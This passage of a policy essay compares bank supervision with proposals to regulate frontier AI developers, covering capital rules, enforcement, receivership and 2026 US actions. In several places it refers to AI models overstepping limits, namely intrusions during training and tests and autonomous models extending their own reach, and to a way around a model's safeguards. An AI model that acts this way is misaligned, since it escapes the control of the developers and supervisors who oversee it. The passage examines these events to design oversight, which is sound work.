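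The more serious problem is that multiplying the three numbers assumes that the developer controls reach. A capable, autonomous model can extend its own reach, so the numbers are not independent. A model in perfect isolation would score zero for reach and therefore zero for risk, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for highly capable models. The intrusions of 2026 suggest that this minimum would have to be high, since an examiner would probably have rated the reach of the models involved as low beforehand.

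Scaling against the industry's leaders is another weakness. If every developer doubled the number of systems its models could affect, nobody's reach score would change, although the possible damage would have grown. A developer's score could fall because a rival had expanded faster. Mehta thinks it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry. A moving scale helps to identify the riskiest developer, but a bank's capital has to cover losses of a given size whatever other banks are doing. A fixed scale for reach would be better for setting an equivalent requirement for AI developers.

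A developer can raise its testing score with little effort. The developer in the example needs another 412 weighted hours. Its own staff could supply them in about 1,370 hours, or eight months of one person's work. Alternatively, it could give the government institute full access, which would raise the weighted value of the 80 hours already worked from 32 to 80 and leave 364 still needed. The coordinator would learn far more from the second route, but a developer may prefer the first. The rule should therefore set a separate minimum for hours by independent testers with full access.

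Testing hours are also a poor measure of results. A thousand hours that uncover ten dangerous faults count the same as a thousand that uncover none, and a slow tester gets more credit than a quick one for the same work. AI agents make the unit even harder to interpret, since 1,000 copies of a testing agent could log 1,000 hours in one hour. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier work and says that heavy testing does not prove a model safe.

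A good robustness score can also miss a situation that nobody thought to test, like the one behind Anthropic's worst incident.

Mehta anticipates some of this and lists seven ways the scheme could fail. Developers might capture the coordinator, or the government might misuse it to spy on or coerce them. Compliance costs could protect large developers from smaller competitors. Some countries might not take part. Strict rules could slow useful research or drive it underground, and developers might race to pass a threshold before controls tightened. Finally, developers might improve their scores without becoming safer. Mehta considers this the most important structural problem and compares it to banks choosing favourable risk models. The proposed remedies are standard tables for autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's own ECAR and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties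 for false reports.

Standard tables would help examiners agree with each other, but the measure they agree on could still be poor. Mehta concedes that the scores are estimates based on other estimates and could give false assurance, but says exercises should test them before anyone relies on them. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but until such exercises show that models with worse scores cause more trouble, the scores are better suited to prompting questions than to deciding automatically what a developer may do.

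### How the bank formula would treat a clean record

A regulator who distrusted new scores might borrow the Basel formula for operational risk, which needs only a company's accounts and past losses. But the formula would produce a perverse result for a developer that has never paid for a catastrophe.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If a developer of roughly that size had a business indicator of $30 billion, and the formula's euro thresholds were treated as dollars, it would need $4.47 billion of capital before any adjustment for past losses. If it had no recorded losses because no disaster had happened yet, the multiplier would fall to ln(e − 1), or about 0.54, and the requirement to $2.4 billion.

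Suppose the developer has an accident and pays $20 billion in damages. This raises its average annual loss over ten years to $2 billion, the multiplier to 1.84 and the capital requirement to $8.2 billion. Before the accident, it would have held enough capital to cover 12% of the loss. Afterwards, it would need more than three times as much capital, when it could least afford to raise it. The real formula also averages the business indicator over three years, so a fast-growing developer would start with even less capital.

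The discount makes some sense for a bank, which suffers many small losses every year, so a decade without card fraud or mistaken payments would be good evidence of strong controls. But going ten years without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence that an AI developer is safe. A regulator could reduce this problem by fixing the multiplier at 1, as the Basel rules allow, or by counting near misses and harm to outsiders as losses. The requirement would then depend mostly on revenue, though, and a developer could be dangerous before it had sold anything.

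### What a workable substitute would need

None of the candidates meets every requirement for a good substitute for bank capital. Such a substitute would have to become stricter as a developer became more dangerous, before anyone was hurt. Examiners would have to be able to check it, and developers should not be able to satisfy it by relabelling staff or choosing more favourable assumptions. Falling short should cost the owners money and lead to restrictions on the company without a long dispute.

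| Candidate | Pays for harm | Gives owners something to lose | Triggers early action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum equity | Up to the company's worth | Yes, up to the same limit | No |
| Bond for victims | Up to the size of the bond | Yes | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Up to about $20 billion | Only premiums and the uninsured part | If the insurer acts |
| Shared industry pool | Perhaps $100 billion or so | Some, for every member | No |
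| Quota for safety work | No | Hardly | No |
| Capability margin | No | Lost revenue | Yes, if tests are accurate |
| Mehta's scores | No | Lost revenue | Yes, if the scores are right |

Several of these candidates combined could come closer to bank capital. An industry pool could pay for accidents costing tens of billions of dollars. Each developer could be required to pay the first $10 billion of any claim itself, so that its owners would still lose money. To act early, a supervisor could set a few limits that examiners can check separately, such as how quickly staff must be able to stop an agent and how many hours independent testers with full access must have spent on it. Breaking any one of these limits should be enough to restrict the model.

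The law would still have to connect the parts of the combined AI system. When a bank loses money on its loans, its capital absorbs the loss, which hurts the owners and brings the bank closer to its supervisor's limits. In the AI system, the pool could pay a claim while the model that caused it kept running, or an examiner could find a serious weakness that cost the owners nothing. A serious incident should therefore automatically raise the share of future claims that the developer pays itself, and bar the developer from giving the model more users or tools until examiners are satisfied with the repair.

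Such a system might do most of what capital does for accidents that a group of rich companies can pay for. It would do much less for a catastrophe that costs trillions of dollars or kills many people, because the pool would be too small and the owners would already have lost everything they could. To prevent such a catastrophe, a supervisor would have to stop the developer in time, often relying on an examiner's judgement.

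## Enforcement, charter revocation and closing a failed firm

Examiners can stop a dangerous company only if their agency has the legal power to act on their findings and the company believes the agency will use it. US bank supervisors have many such powers and routinely use the milder ones. When they close a bank, it is almost always because the bank has run out of capital or cash, not because of misconduct.

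### The steps a supervisor can take

If a bank fails to correct a problem identified in a matter requiring attention (MRA), the agency may ask the bank's directors for a written promise to fix it. This informal agreement is confidential, and no court will enforce it. The agency can also issue a cease-and-desist order, which is public and can forbid a practice or require the bank to correct a problem. Most banks consent. A bank that refuses gets a hearing before an administrative judge and can then appeal to a federal court. In an emergency, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to suspend it.

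Most of these powers come from 12 USC 1818, *Termination of status as insured depository institution*, though the title describes only the first part of the statute. The table shows only roughly how often agencies take each step, because informal agreements are confidential.

| Step | Legal basis | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Informal agreement | General supervisory powers | Common |
| Cease-and-desist order | 12 USC 1818(b) | Regularly |
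| Fine | 12 USC 1818(i) and 93(b) | Regularly |
| Removal of a manager or employee | 12 USC 1818(e) | Regularly, mostly former staff |
| Limit on growth | Part of an order under 1818(b) | Rarely at large banks |
| End of deposit insurance | 12 USC 1818(a) | Very rarely |
| Receivership | 12 USC 191 | More than 500 banks since 2000, including state banks |
| Forfeiture after a money-laundering conviction | 12 USC 93(d) | Never, as of late 2024 |

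Fines are small compared with a large bank's profits. *Violation of provisions of chapter* (12 USC 93) allows fines of up to $5,000 a day for an ordinary violation. For a knowing violation that causes a substantial loss or gain, the limit for a bank is $1 million a day or 1% of its assets, whichever is less. Inflation adjustments have since more than doubled these amounts, but a year of fines at $2 million a day would still total only $730 million.

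The OCC can punish the managers responsible by removing them. It must show three things: misconduct; harm to the bank or its depositors, or a gain to the manager; and dishonesty, or wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. A removed manager generally cannot work at any insured bank. In 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million fine from the agency.

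### Why misconduct rarely costs a bank its charter

A national bank can lose its charter if its directors knowingly break the national banking laws, but the Comptroller must first sue and win in federal court. In 1992 Congress added a shorter process for money laundering. If a court convicts a national bank of certain laundering offences, the OCC must announce that it intends to end the charter, and it must hold a hearing. For some related offences, such as failing to report suspicious transactions, the OCC can choose whether to do this. It must then consider how much senior managers knew, whether the bank cooperated and improved its controls, and whether local people would lose banking services.

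American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used* explains how banks avoided charter revocation, the "death penalty", for 32 years. HSBC, which let drug cartels launder more than $881 million, and U.S. Bancorp both avoided conviction through agreements with prosecutors. Riggs pleaded guilty to a related offence in 2005, but another bank had already agreed to buy it. Daniel Stipano, a former OCC official, said a revocation hearing for a large bank could harm the wider economy.

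TD Bank came closest to charter revocation in October 2024, when it became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to launder money. A letter from the U.S. Department of Justice to Senator Elizabeth Warren shows that the plea avoided the charter law because the bank admitted only a general conspiracy charge, which did not require a revocation hearing. Its parent company, which had no national bank charter to lose, admitted breaking the reporting and control rules themselves. The department said it had consulted the OCC and other regulators and weighed the harm to people not at fault. TD paid about $3.09 billion in all.

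Rohit Chopra, then a member of the FDIC's board, complained that too many plea deals avoided the charges that can close a bank, according to American Banker's *Chopra calls on FDIC to step up AML enforcement after TD case*. The complaint is fair, but a harsher law seems unlikely to help. The 1992 law already required a hearing on revoking the bank's charter after certain convictions, and prosecutors responded by choosing other charges.

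### Prompt corrective action

Supervisors hesitate to close banks that are short of capital, as they did with savings and loan associations in the 1980s. In 1991 Congress tried to limit their freedom to wait. Under prompt corrective action (12 USC 1831o), a bank's capital ratios put it in one of five categories, and the restrictions on the bank tighten as it drops to lower categories.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | CET1 | Leverage | Main consequence |
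|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 10% | 8% | 6.5% | 5% | None |
| Adequately capitalized | At least 8% | 6% | 4.5% | 4% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | 6% | 4.5% | 4% | Must file a recovery plan and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | 4% | 3% | 3% | Supervisor must also take steps such as forcing a share sale or replacing managers |
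| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Receiver or conservator, normally within 90 days |

A bank's weakest ratio decides its category. The example bank's $2 billion loss cut its leverage ratio from 6.5% to 4.6%, which by itself would move the bank from well capitalized to adequately capitalized. But its capital is now 7.1% of its risk-weighted assets, so it is undercapitalized and must file a recovery plan unless it also has about $540 million of long-term debt or loan-loss reserves that count towards total capital. Another $2.6 billion of losses would make it critically undercapitalized, even though it would still have $1.9 billion of capital on its books.

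That $1.9 billion can protect the insurance fund only if the bank has valued its assets correctly. The FDIC's average loss, about 22% of a failed bank's assets, suggests that many banks' accounts hid far larger losses.

The evidence is mixed on whether the mandatory steps reduced delay and losses. *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios after the law without taking more credit risk to compensate. Banks were also recovering from a recession at the time, which makes the law's effect harder to isolate.

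The 2008 crisis was a harder test of prompt corrective action. *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed still cost the insurance fund money. The losses were about as large, relative to assets, as at failed banks that had never gone through it. *When Time Is Not on Our Side* (Cole and White, 2017) estimates that delayed closures cost up to $18.5 billion, or 37% of the cost of 433 bank failures between 2007 and 2014. Its proposed method, which subtracts expected losses on bad loans from reported capital, would have closed banks earlier.

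The law seems to have encouraged banks to hold more capital, but it did not get failing banks closed early enough. Its triggers depend on reported capital, which often falls only after a bank is already in trouble. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized until the week it failed. An automatic rule for AI developers would have the same weakness if it relied on a measure that worsened only after an accident.

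### The cap on Wells Fargo

After Wells Fargo staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve imposed a sanction between a fine and closure. In February 2018 it barred the bank from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, which were $1.95 trillion according to B2BLocal. The bank could keep serving its customers, but to make more of one kind of loan it had to reduce its other assets.

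To have its asset cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to improve its governance and risk management and have an outside party review the work. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap in June 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) calls the cap an unprecedented punishment and reports that the bank's shares surged when it was lifted. The rest of the order lasted until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) decided, after a second outside review, that the bank had also shown its improvements were effective.

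A growth cap costs a bank more the longer it lasts, while a fine is a single known cost that shareholders can soon forget. If Wells Fargo had grown by 4% a year without its cap, it would have had about $2.57 trillion of assets after seven years, some $620 billion more than the cap allowed. At a profit of 1% of assets, the cap would have cost it about $6 billion in the seventh year alone.

The cap did not make the bank improve quickly, and nobody can know how long the repairs would have taken without it. Regulators evidently thought asset caps were useful, because the OCC imposed one on TD's two US banks in 2024. The banks could not exceed $434 billion in assets and needed permission to open branches or offer new products (Fortune, 2024). The OCC can also make them shrink by up to 7% if they miss its deadlines for repairs. A lawyer quoted in American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that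 asset caps are here to stay* thinks growth caps suit large institutions because the caps focus directors on fixing the problem.

### Capping an AI developer

A similar order could forbid an AI developer from using more compute on its next model than it used on its last. Customers would keep the models they already had, and examiners could check the total compute against the developer's chips and logs. The cap would have to include rented chips and affiliates' chips, or the developer could train on those instead.

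Unlike an asset cap, a compute cap would become less restrictive over time, because better training methods would let the developer train more capable models with the same compute. A supervisor who wanted to hold capability constant would have to keep lowering the cap, using an estimate of training efficiency that the developer would dispute.

The supervisor could cap the growth of a model's deployment, for example by barring new customers or limiting the number of chips that run it, so that a fault affects fewer people. But a cap would not have helped with the intrusions of 2026, because those happened during training and tests. For such faults, the supervisor should limit what the developer's own agents can access. A cap also doesn't reduce existing activity, so it is the wrong response to a model that is already dangerous.

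A cap on an AI developer would hurt much sooner than the asset cap on Wells Fargo did. If rivals' time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a developer that did not improve its models for a year would have about a tenth of their horizon. The threat of even a three-month cap might therefore get a fault fixed quickly. But a supervisor might hesitate to impose one if the developer's customers and researchers would then move to a less careful rival.

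### How a receiver keeps a bank running

When a bank fails, supervisors try to close the company without interrupting its services. FDIC staff usually spend weeks valuing the bank and privately inviting bids. The OCC then closes it, typically on a Friday, and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The OCC can do this without a prior hearing, though the bank has 30 days to challenge the decision in court. Over the weekend the FDIC transfers the deposits and often many of the loans to the winning bidder. Cards and cheques keep working, and the branches reopen on Monday under new ownership, while the old shareholders usually lose everything.

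If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can run the business through a bridge bank, a temporary national bank that may last two years, or longer with extensions. As receiver, the FDIC can cancel contracts that cost too much, while suppliers generally cannot end their contracts merely because the bank has failed. The FDIC can use its insurance fund to pay staff and depositors while it looks for a buyer.

The largest banking groups must prepare resolution plans for their own failure. A plan lists the services that customers and other banks depend on, the subsidiaries that provide them, and the staff, software and contracts each service needs. If the payments system belongs to a subsidiary that would go bankrupt with the parent, the bank can move it in advance to a subsidiary with its own funding. In 2016 the Federal Reserve and FDIC judged that the plans of five of the eight most important US groups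 were not credible and made those groups revise them.

Even a good resolution plan may be hard to carry out. A small bank has many possible buyers, but only another giant could buy a bank with $3 trillion of assets, and the merged bank would be even harder to close. Foreign regulators might seize the failed bank's local subsidiaries to protect depositors in their own countries. Other banks could lose money on their contracts with the failed bank and face runs themselves. The largest US bank to fail, Washington Mutual in 2008, had about $307 billion of assets, so nobody has tried the process on a bank ten times that size. Credit Suisse had a resolution plan, but the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS instead of using the plan.

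### What the US government did to AI models in 2026

No US law requires a licence to release a frontier model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to new models. The order imposed no licensing or preclearance, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Reddy argues in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that participation was never likely to stay voluntary. The government tests models against a classified benchmark, so a developer has to take part to learn whether its model is covered.

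Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

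The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic had seen used only to find minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who blamed the company's response to the government's concerns. The government's letter gave no specific details, so outsiders had little basis for judging.

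In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was deciding who could use new models early, although an official denied that it approved releases.

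*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects to doing so by secret standards. The voluntary framework was still unpublished in October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). That month Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He claimed that the government had imposed them within two hours of Anthropic's refusal to withdraw a model, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

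Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no basis in statute. Export controls have a statutory basis, but Congress wrote them to keep technology from foreigners, so they fit badly when the danger is a fault in the model that an American could exploit just as easily. The OCC can seize a bank without a hearing, but only on grounds that Congress has listed.

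### Revoking an AI developer's licence

The June order affected only two models for 18 days, but it gives some idea of what revocation would involve. It showed that a developer can switch off a model for the public within hours, but that this leaves customers with a lot of work. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for connections to the two models throughout their software, including in products bought from other companies, and disable or reroute them. A replacement model might need new checks on performance and data handling. Customers could at least switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed available.

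If the government revoked a developer's whole licence, its customers would have to go to rivals, which might not have enough chips. Suppose the closed developer served a third of the market and its rivals could each handle 10% more work. They could take on only a fifth of its customers' work until they gained access to its chips. A receiver should therefore keep older, safer models running for a while, much as a bridge bank keeps accounts open. AI has no equivalent of the FDIC's fund to pay for this, so the law could require each developer to set aside enough cash to run its basic services for several months.

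Government users would complicate the decision. An agency that relied on a model for defence or intelligence work would have a strong reason to ask for an exemption, and the receiver might be unable to reach copies on classified networks. If the government exempted itself, it would keep using a model it considered too dangerous for everyone else. Regulators would also be reluctant to close a developer that the armed forces depended on, just as they are reluctant to close a bank that matters to the whole economy.

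Securing the model weights would be the receiver's most urgent task, because a stolen copy works as well as the original, whereas a bank's loans are legal claims that a thief cannot collect on by copying the agreements. The weights may be on the developer's own machines, at cloud companies that sell access to the model, and in data centres abroad. The receiver would have to find every copy and take control of the passwords and encryption keys before the staff knew about the closure. Deleting everything might destroy evidence and models that were safe to use, so it would probably be better to store the dangerous weights securely under the control of more than one agency.

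A developer's staff would still know its methods after its license was revoked. Some would join rivals, and others might start again in a country without a licensing system. Export controls can restrict what technical information they share with foreigners, but the government could not reasonably stop hundreds of researchers from working. Closing one developer could therefore spread its methods to several others. An AI company's resolution plan should list the copies of its weights and the people needed to secure them, and examiners should test the plan by ordering the company, without advance notice, to switch off a model.

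### A solvent but unsafe company

An AI developer might lose its licence while it was highly profitable. The OCC can appoint a receiver for even a solvent bank if the bank hides its records from examiners or wilfully violates a final cease-and-desist order. But most of the process assumes that the company has failed. The receiver sells the remaining assets to repay creditors, and the owners have little to lose because their shares are already almost worthless.

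The owners of a developer worth $1 trillion would fight its closure in court and might demand compensation. Federal courts have rejected such claims from the owners of seized banks, partly because anyone who invests in a bank knows that the government may take it over. People who bought shares in an AI company before Congress created a licence would have a better argument. Selling the developer to a rival could preserve much of its value, but the buyer would also get the dangerous model, and the market would lose a competitor.

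Bank conservatorship fits an AI developer better than receivership. A conservator takes over from the managers and tries to repair the company, and the owners keep their shares. At an AI developer, a conservator could stop training and lock away one model while continuing to sell the others. Few people outside the industry could do this well, so the agency would need to recruit candidates in advance.

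A conservatorship can also last far longer than planned. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac entered conservatorship in 2008 and were still in it more than 15 years later. A long conservatorship of a frontier developer would be dangerous because it would give the government control of models that it might want for its own purposes. Congress would need to set a short time limit, let a court decide on any extension, and forbid the conservator from giving government agencies more access than they had before.

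## What current proposals for AI developers take from banking

Current proposals for AI developers copy only parts of bank regulation. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act borrows the most, including a charter that the government can withdraw. Other proposals borrow only the use of examiners. The Trump administration has considered an industry body like the one that polices stockbrokers, and the main draft bill in Congress relies on private verifiers.

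### Jayapal's charter

Jayapal, a Democrat who represents most of Seattle, released her plan on 1 October 2026 as a legislative framework rather than an introduced bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies, oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Charter fees would fund the Authority, much as bank fees fund the OCC, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it.

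Every charter would need new approval after ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. Companies would also have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and harm to the public. Unlike banking's safety and soundness standard, this duty would clearly cover a profitable company that endangers outsiders.

Each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. The board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The company would also have to recognize and bargain with its workers' union.

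Companies would have to prove that high-risk systems are safe in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. Officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing the systems in use. Companies would also need an emergency shutdown mechanism that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order. Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal says the continuous oversight is modeled on bank charters and the testing on the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

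The intrusions of 2026 showed that approval before release would come too late for some dangers. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), an older proposal, would deal with this by licensing each stage. Microsoft, for example, would need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it.

The framework would also break up several of the largest AI companies. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors including retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. Google would have to separate its models from both its search engine and its data centres, and Amazon would have to separate its models from the business that rents out computing power. The framework would ban shared directors, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals,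 and a company that used its dominance to suppress competitors could face a separation order. The parent companies of banks also generally have to stay out of other industries, but most never owned such a wide range of businesses.

Companies that refused the terms, broke them or endangered the public would have to shut down. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal adds that executives could face criminal penalties for reckless or repeated offences. Existing federal and state laws would still apply, and breaking them would also violate the charter and bring what Jayapal's announcement calls "serious, mandatory consequences". But prosecutors spared TD Bank a hearing on its charter by choosing a different charge, and they might do the same for an AI company that millions of people rely on.

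### What the charter leaves open

As Broadband Breakfast points out, the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. This leaves unclear whether a hospital software firm that adapts another company's model would need a charter. The $1 billion threshold is also a poor guide to danger. A $2 billion company that makes AI bookkeeping software would need Congress's approval, while a small laboratory with a far more dangerous model would go to the new authority.

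Before free banking, a bank's founders had to ask their state legislature for a charter. Having Congress vote on AI companies' charters would revive that system. The companies would have a strong reason to court the politicians who vote on their survival. A deadlocked Congress might also let a careful company's charter lapse.

Some of the bans are too broad to apply literally. Jayapal's article proposes prohibiting models with "rogue capabilities and catastrophic risks", including any that could facilitate crime. Any model that can write a business email can also write a fraudulent one, so the authority would have to decide how much help to a criminal is too much. The framework's supporters have not shown how to measure that.

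Jayapal's article mentions no minimum level of capital, although capital is central to bank regulation. Broadband Breakfast lists "AI bonds" among the framework's subjects. If these are bonds that companies post against the harm they might do, they would serve some of the same purpose as capital, provided they were large enough. The framework's other main financial measure, a "Monopoly Data Tax", would take money that technology companies made from personal data and distribute it to the public, but would not set any aside for the victims of an accident.

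### Examiners without a charter

Wills would have examiners oversee AI developers with the kind of discretion that bank examiners have, and supervisors could revoke a developer's licence in extreme cases. Developers would begin by regularly reporting their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors would ask for more when something worried them. Companies that were open about their problems could expect lighter treatment. Supervisors would also learn about abilities that a developer had discovered but not announced, and about how it used its own models.

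Wills thinks supervisors could also use this knowledge to stage the release of new abilities, so that critical institutions have time to prepare. If a model were unusually good at finding software flaws, for instance, supervisors could let power companies use it to repair their systems before the public got access. The government did something similar in June 2026, when it let cyber defenders regain access to Anthropic's Mythos model before other customers, but it had to use export controls to do it.

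The largest banks and nuclear power plants get the most intensive supervision, with a dedicated team watching one company all the time. This is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents would be very damaging and there are few companies to watch. It is most useful where the companies are hard to understand and can deteriorate between annual inspections. Frontier AI meets these conditions well, with perhaps three to six American companies in the field. Examiners who can ask for anything at any time are also harder to fool than inspectors who arrive on a known date with a known checklist.

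A dedicated team would start by asking how a developer manages risk, and would investigate further if the answers seemed wrong. It might repeat a safety test that had produced a surprisingly good result. To do that, it might need records of the model's reasoning, logs of its output, and a version of the model without the usual refusals. It would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The team could do much of this work remotely, except for any study of the model weights.

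Even a large team of examiners would depend on the company to sort its information. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like its four intrusions. Twenty examiners reading one transcript a minute would need about 200 years to read them all. They would instead have to check the company's search method and a sample of its results, or use AI systems of their own.

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, argued in the Financial Times for copying bank supervision more literally. The Arabic version of his article, *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* (Hughes, 2026), calls for a new AI supervision office whose examiners would work alongside each frontier laboratory from the early design of a model. Chief examiners would move to another company every three years, instead of the five the OCC allows, because AI changes faster than banking.

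Hughes would also adapt the bank stress test. Each company would have to show that its staff could override or switch off AI systems that had gained control of power grids, payment networks or transport, in a scenario the staff had not seen beforehand. This is a better use of the banking precedent than a new risk score, because examiners could watch and time the attempt. Hughes cites the Federal Reserve's practice of keeping scenarios secret so that banks cannot rehearse. The Federal Reserve has since voted to make its scenarios more open, but openness matters less for an emergency drill that sets no capital requirement, and examiners would learn very little if staff knew the scenario in advance.

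Hughes disagrees with Jayapal about whether Congress should tackle AI's harms all at once. He thinks Congress failed to regulate social media because it tried to address everything from privacy to teenagers' mental health at once, and that this time it should begin with the safety of AI models. Jayapal argues that tackling harms one at a time lets lobbyists divide their opponents and stall each bill. Both accounts of the past are plausible, but a new agency would have enough trouble hiring people who can examine a frontier model without also having to police shopping prices and union recognition.

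The advocacy group ARI (2026) makes a proposal similar to Hughes's. The government would examine each developer from the outset, checking whether it follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Developers would also report confidentially every quarter on how far AI was automating their research, because this automation could make AI progress too fast for any fixed schedule for reviewing the standards.

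### An industry body like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it and must follow its rules, and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for frontier AI. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this body would vet models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary.

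*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Google had already backed this structure in June, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version that would report to the SEC. Most large developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but an April article in Lawfare notes that the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

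Thomas gives the details that the other proposals leave out. Any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the body, and the public supervisor would update that threshold. The body's staff would audit developers from the selection of training data onwards, and even models used only by the developer's own employees would have to pass safety tests. The body could order extra testing or stricter monitoring. The supervisor would handle serious violations and could suspend a model or impose a large fine.

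The main reason to use a private body is that it can pay higher salaries. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that. Companies that supply computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold the money. A levy of 0.1% on $300 billion of computing would raise $300 million, enough to employ 300 such engineers.

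The body's independence would depend on who sat on its board. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Only the board could remove its members. Thomas thinks this protection matters more now that the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Gadinis (2026) shares the concern in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, and prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

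A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. Thomas intends this rule to select governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let the industry block anyone it expected to be strict. Bank executives have no such veto over the appointment of the Comptroller of the Currency.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory organizations should have only a narrow role in AI regulation, as one part of it but never the whole (Steele 2026, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*). He worries about locking in a system that serves a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, objects that companies are warning about their own technology and then asking for more freedom to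 regulate themselves. Wilkins wants public oversight in which workers and civil society have a say.

Thomas's public supervisor would partly address this objection, since it could write a rule itself if the industry body failed to. But it would then need many of the experts that the industry body was supposed to supply. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the SEC has followed roughly this path with self-regulators, moving "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". The institute recounts that Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after experience had shown gaps in self-regulation. An AI industry body might likewise end up as an extra layer between developers and a federal regulator.

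The design also faces a legal objection. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Thomas tries to keep private parties from making law by requiring the supervisor to approve every rule and letting it enforce the rules directly. Even with these safeguards, an AI body modeled on FINRA would be legally vulnerable if the courts ruled against FINRA.

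### Private verifiers and auditors

The draft Great American AI Act would not require AI developers to hold a licence. According to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would cover catastrophic risk, the security of model weights, and decisions about releasing models or using them inside the company. Developers would also have to publish a report on each new model by the time they deployed it.

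DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft also requires a form of third-party audit and protects whistleblowers. Banks hire outside auditors too, but government examiners can check the auditors' work and order changes. Federal testing of models would be voluntary under the draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

The draft defines catastrophic risk more precisely than most companies' own frameworks do. According to Broadband Breakfast, the definition covers a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping to build a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. It doesn't specify how probable the harm must be, so two auditors could agree that an accident might kill 60 people and still disagree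 about whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of it was acceptable.

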